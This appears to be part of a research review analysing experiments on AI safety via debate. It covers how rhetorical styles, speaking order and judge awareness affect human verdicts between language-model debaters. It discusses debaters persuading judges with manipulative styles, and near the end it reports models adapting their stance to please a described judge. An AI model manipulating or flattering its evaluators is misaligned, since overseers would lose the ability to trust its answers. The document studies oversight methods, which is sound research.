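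### Rhetorical styles

Judges may also respond to how a debater argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with four detective stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent person whom readers had tended to suspect. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. Marks in the carpet implicate a guest in pointed heels, but an innocent colonel is wearing a baggy suit with large pockets.

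Each side described the scene, made its case and gave a rebuttal. Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's case and rebuttal in a style meant to exploit one of four biases (anchoring, fallacy oversight, pro-jargon or verbosity). For each of the four stories, they kept one plain debate and made two versions of each style for the true side and two for the false side, which makes 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. The analysis covers 369 people, each of whom judged one debate without seeing the story.

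| Debate | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker uses the style | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker uses the style | 149 | 49.7% |

The last two rows differ by 17.2 percentage points. Half of this, 8.6 points, is the average shift towards the manipulated side (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Differences between the stories can't explain the overall shift, because the researchers manipulated each side equally often in every story.

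Compared with the plain debates, the second speaker gained 21 points by using one of the styles, while the first speaker gained nothing. This difference may be chance, since only 72 people judged plain debates, but it leaves some doubt whether the styles help everyone who uses them. Verbosity, which had the largest estimated effect, also gave the manipulated side an extra reason with supporting facts from the story, so judges who moved towards that side may have been responding to the evidence.

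The debates also gave judges little help in finding the culprit. In the plain debates, 37 of 72 people chose correctly, about as many as would by guessing. Style probably matters more when judges have little other help. Khan and colleagues' judges were right 88 per cent of the time. If a style changed the odds of their verdicts by the same factor as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, using it for the false side would lower that figure to about 84 per cent.

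### Who speaks first

Liu and colleagues found that their judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second, which they treat as a large effect of speaking order. But the true side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the comparison is also between different stories.

Those stories differed in difficulty. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72 and 66 per cent in the two stories where the true side spoke first, and 51 and 29 per cent in the other two. Accuracy in the last two stories differed by 22 points, as much as the supposed effect of order, even though the order was the same in both.

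Order may still have mattered. Six AI models also judged the plain debates and chose the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts, so the first speaker's case was not obviously stronger, although people and models may differ in what they find convincing. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that the second speaker had an advantage when an AI model judged debates in which the debaters took turns. An order effect in one kind of judge is therefore weak evidence of its direction in another.

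Order effects should be among the easier biases to correct because the developer controls the order. Irving and colleagues suggested letting both debaters write at the same time, holding each debate twice with the roles reversed, or giving one side a handicap, as in Go, where the second player gets extra points. Simultaneous writing isn't enough by itself because the judge still reads one statement before the other, so in their 2026 study Carro and colleagues also prepared a second copy of every debate with the arguments swapped.

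### Whether judges notice

After giving their verdicts, people said whether they had noticed biased arguing and which side had done more of it. Of the 297 who judged manipulated debates, 88 (30 per cent) correctly identified the manipulated side. Those 88 chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else.

This might mean that people resist manipulation once they recognise it, or that they were reluctant to say the side they had voted for was biased, since they answered the question after choosing a winner. People also reported bias in 49 per cent of plain debates and 55 per cent of manipulated ones, so some of the correct identifications were probably lucky guesses.

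Judges who identified the manipulated side were no better at finding the culprit (52 per cent, against 51 per cent for the others). The manipulated side was telling the truth about half the time, so distrusting it led judges away from the truth about as often as towards it. Neither experience of judging debates nor familiarity with the bias clearly protected them. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, which is another reason to be cautious about giving confident verdicts more weight.

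Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to physical evidence, because people who mentioned it were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for everyone else. However, 53 of the 56 people who mentioned it had judged one of the two easier stories. Physical evidence helped greatly in the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 people who relied on it were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the other easy story, people who relied on it did slightly worse than the rest. Judges may therefore have benefited from noticing one decisive clue, which is harder to put into an instruction than attending to physical evidence in general.

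### Whether biases compromise debate

The conclusion in Liu and colleagues' title goes further than their experiment. They rewrote one side's turns but left the other side's unchanged. The opponent's replies were written for the plain version of the debate, so it could not complain about the jargon or point out that a conclusion didn't follow. Liu and colleagues write that presentation can influence judges even when an opponent has the opportunity to respond, but no opponent in these debates could respond to the presentation. Debate relies on that kind of reply, so the experiment doesn't test the central claim.

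They also kept a manipulated debate only if at least one of the six AI models moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate the effect these styles would have in an ordinary debate. This is less of a problem if the aim is to learn about training, because training also reinforces whatever persuades the judge.

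Only one side used a style in each debate. In self-play, both debaters would learn the style, and if it helped true and false answers equally, much of the effect might cancel out. A style that helps the false side more is the greater danger. The 8.6-point figure averages over both sides, so it doesn't show whether any of the four styles favors false answers.

There is also reason to expect stronger effects than Liu and colleagues found, because their debaters followed written instructions and never learned from human verdicts. Training on such verdicts could produce more effective styles, including some that still work after an opponent replies. The manipulated side won 59 per cent of the debates, and even that advantage would be enough for training to reinforce a style.

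The styles were also the same for every judge, whereas an AI system might adapt to the person it is trying to persuade. Carro and colleagues (2025) gave four language models a description of a judge and let them choose which side of a moral or political question to defend. The models tended to choose the side the described judge would favour, even when they had earlier given the opposite answer. But they were more persuasive when they defended their earlier answer, which is mildly encouraging for the central claim. The actual judge was an AI model instructed to be objective, so the experiment doesn't show how well adapting to a judge would work on people.
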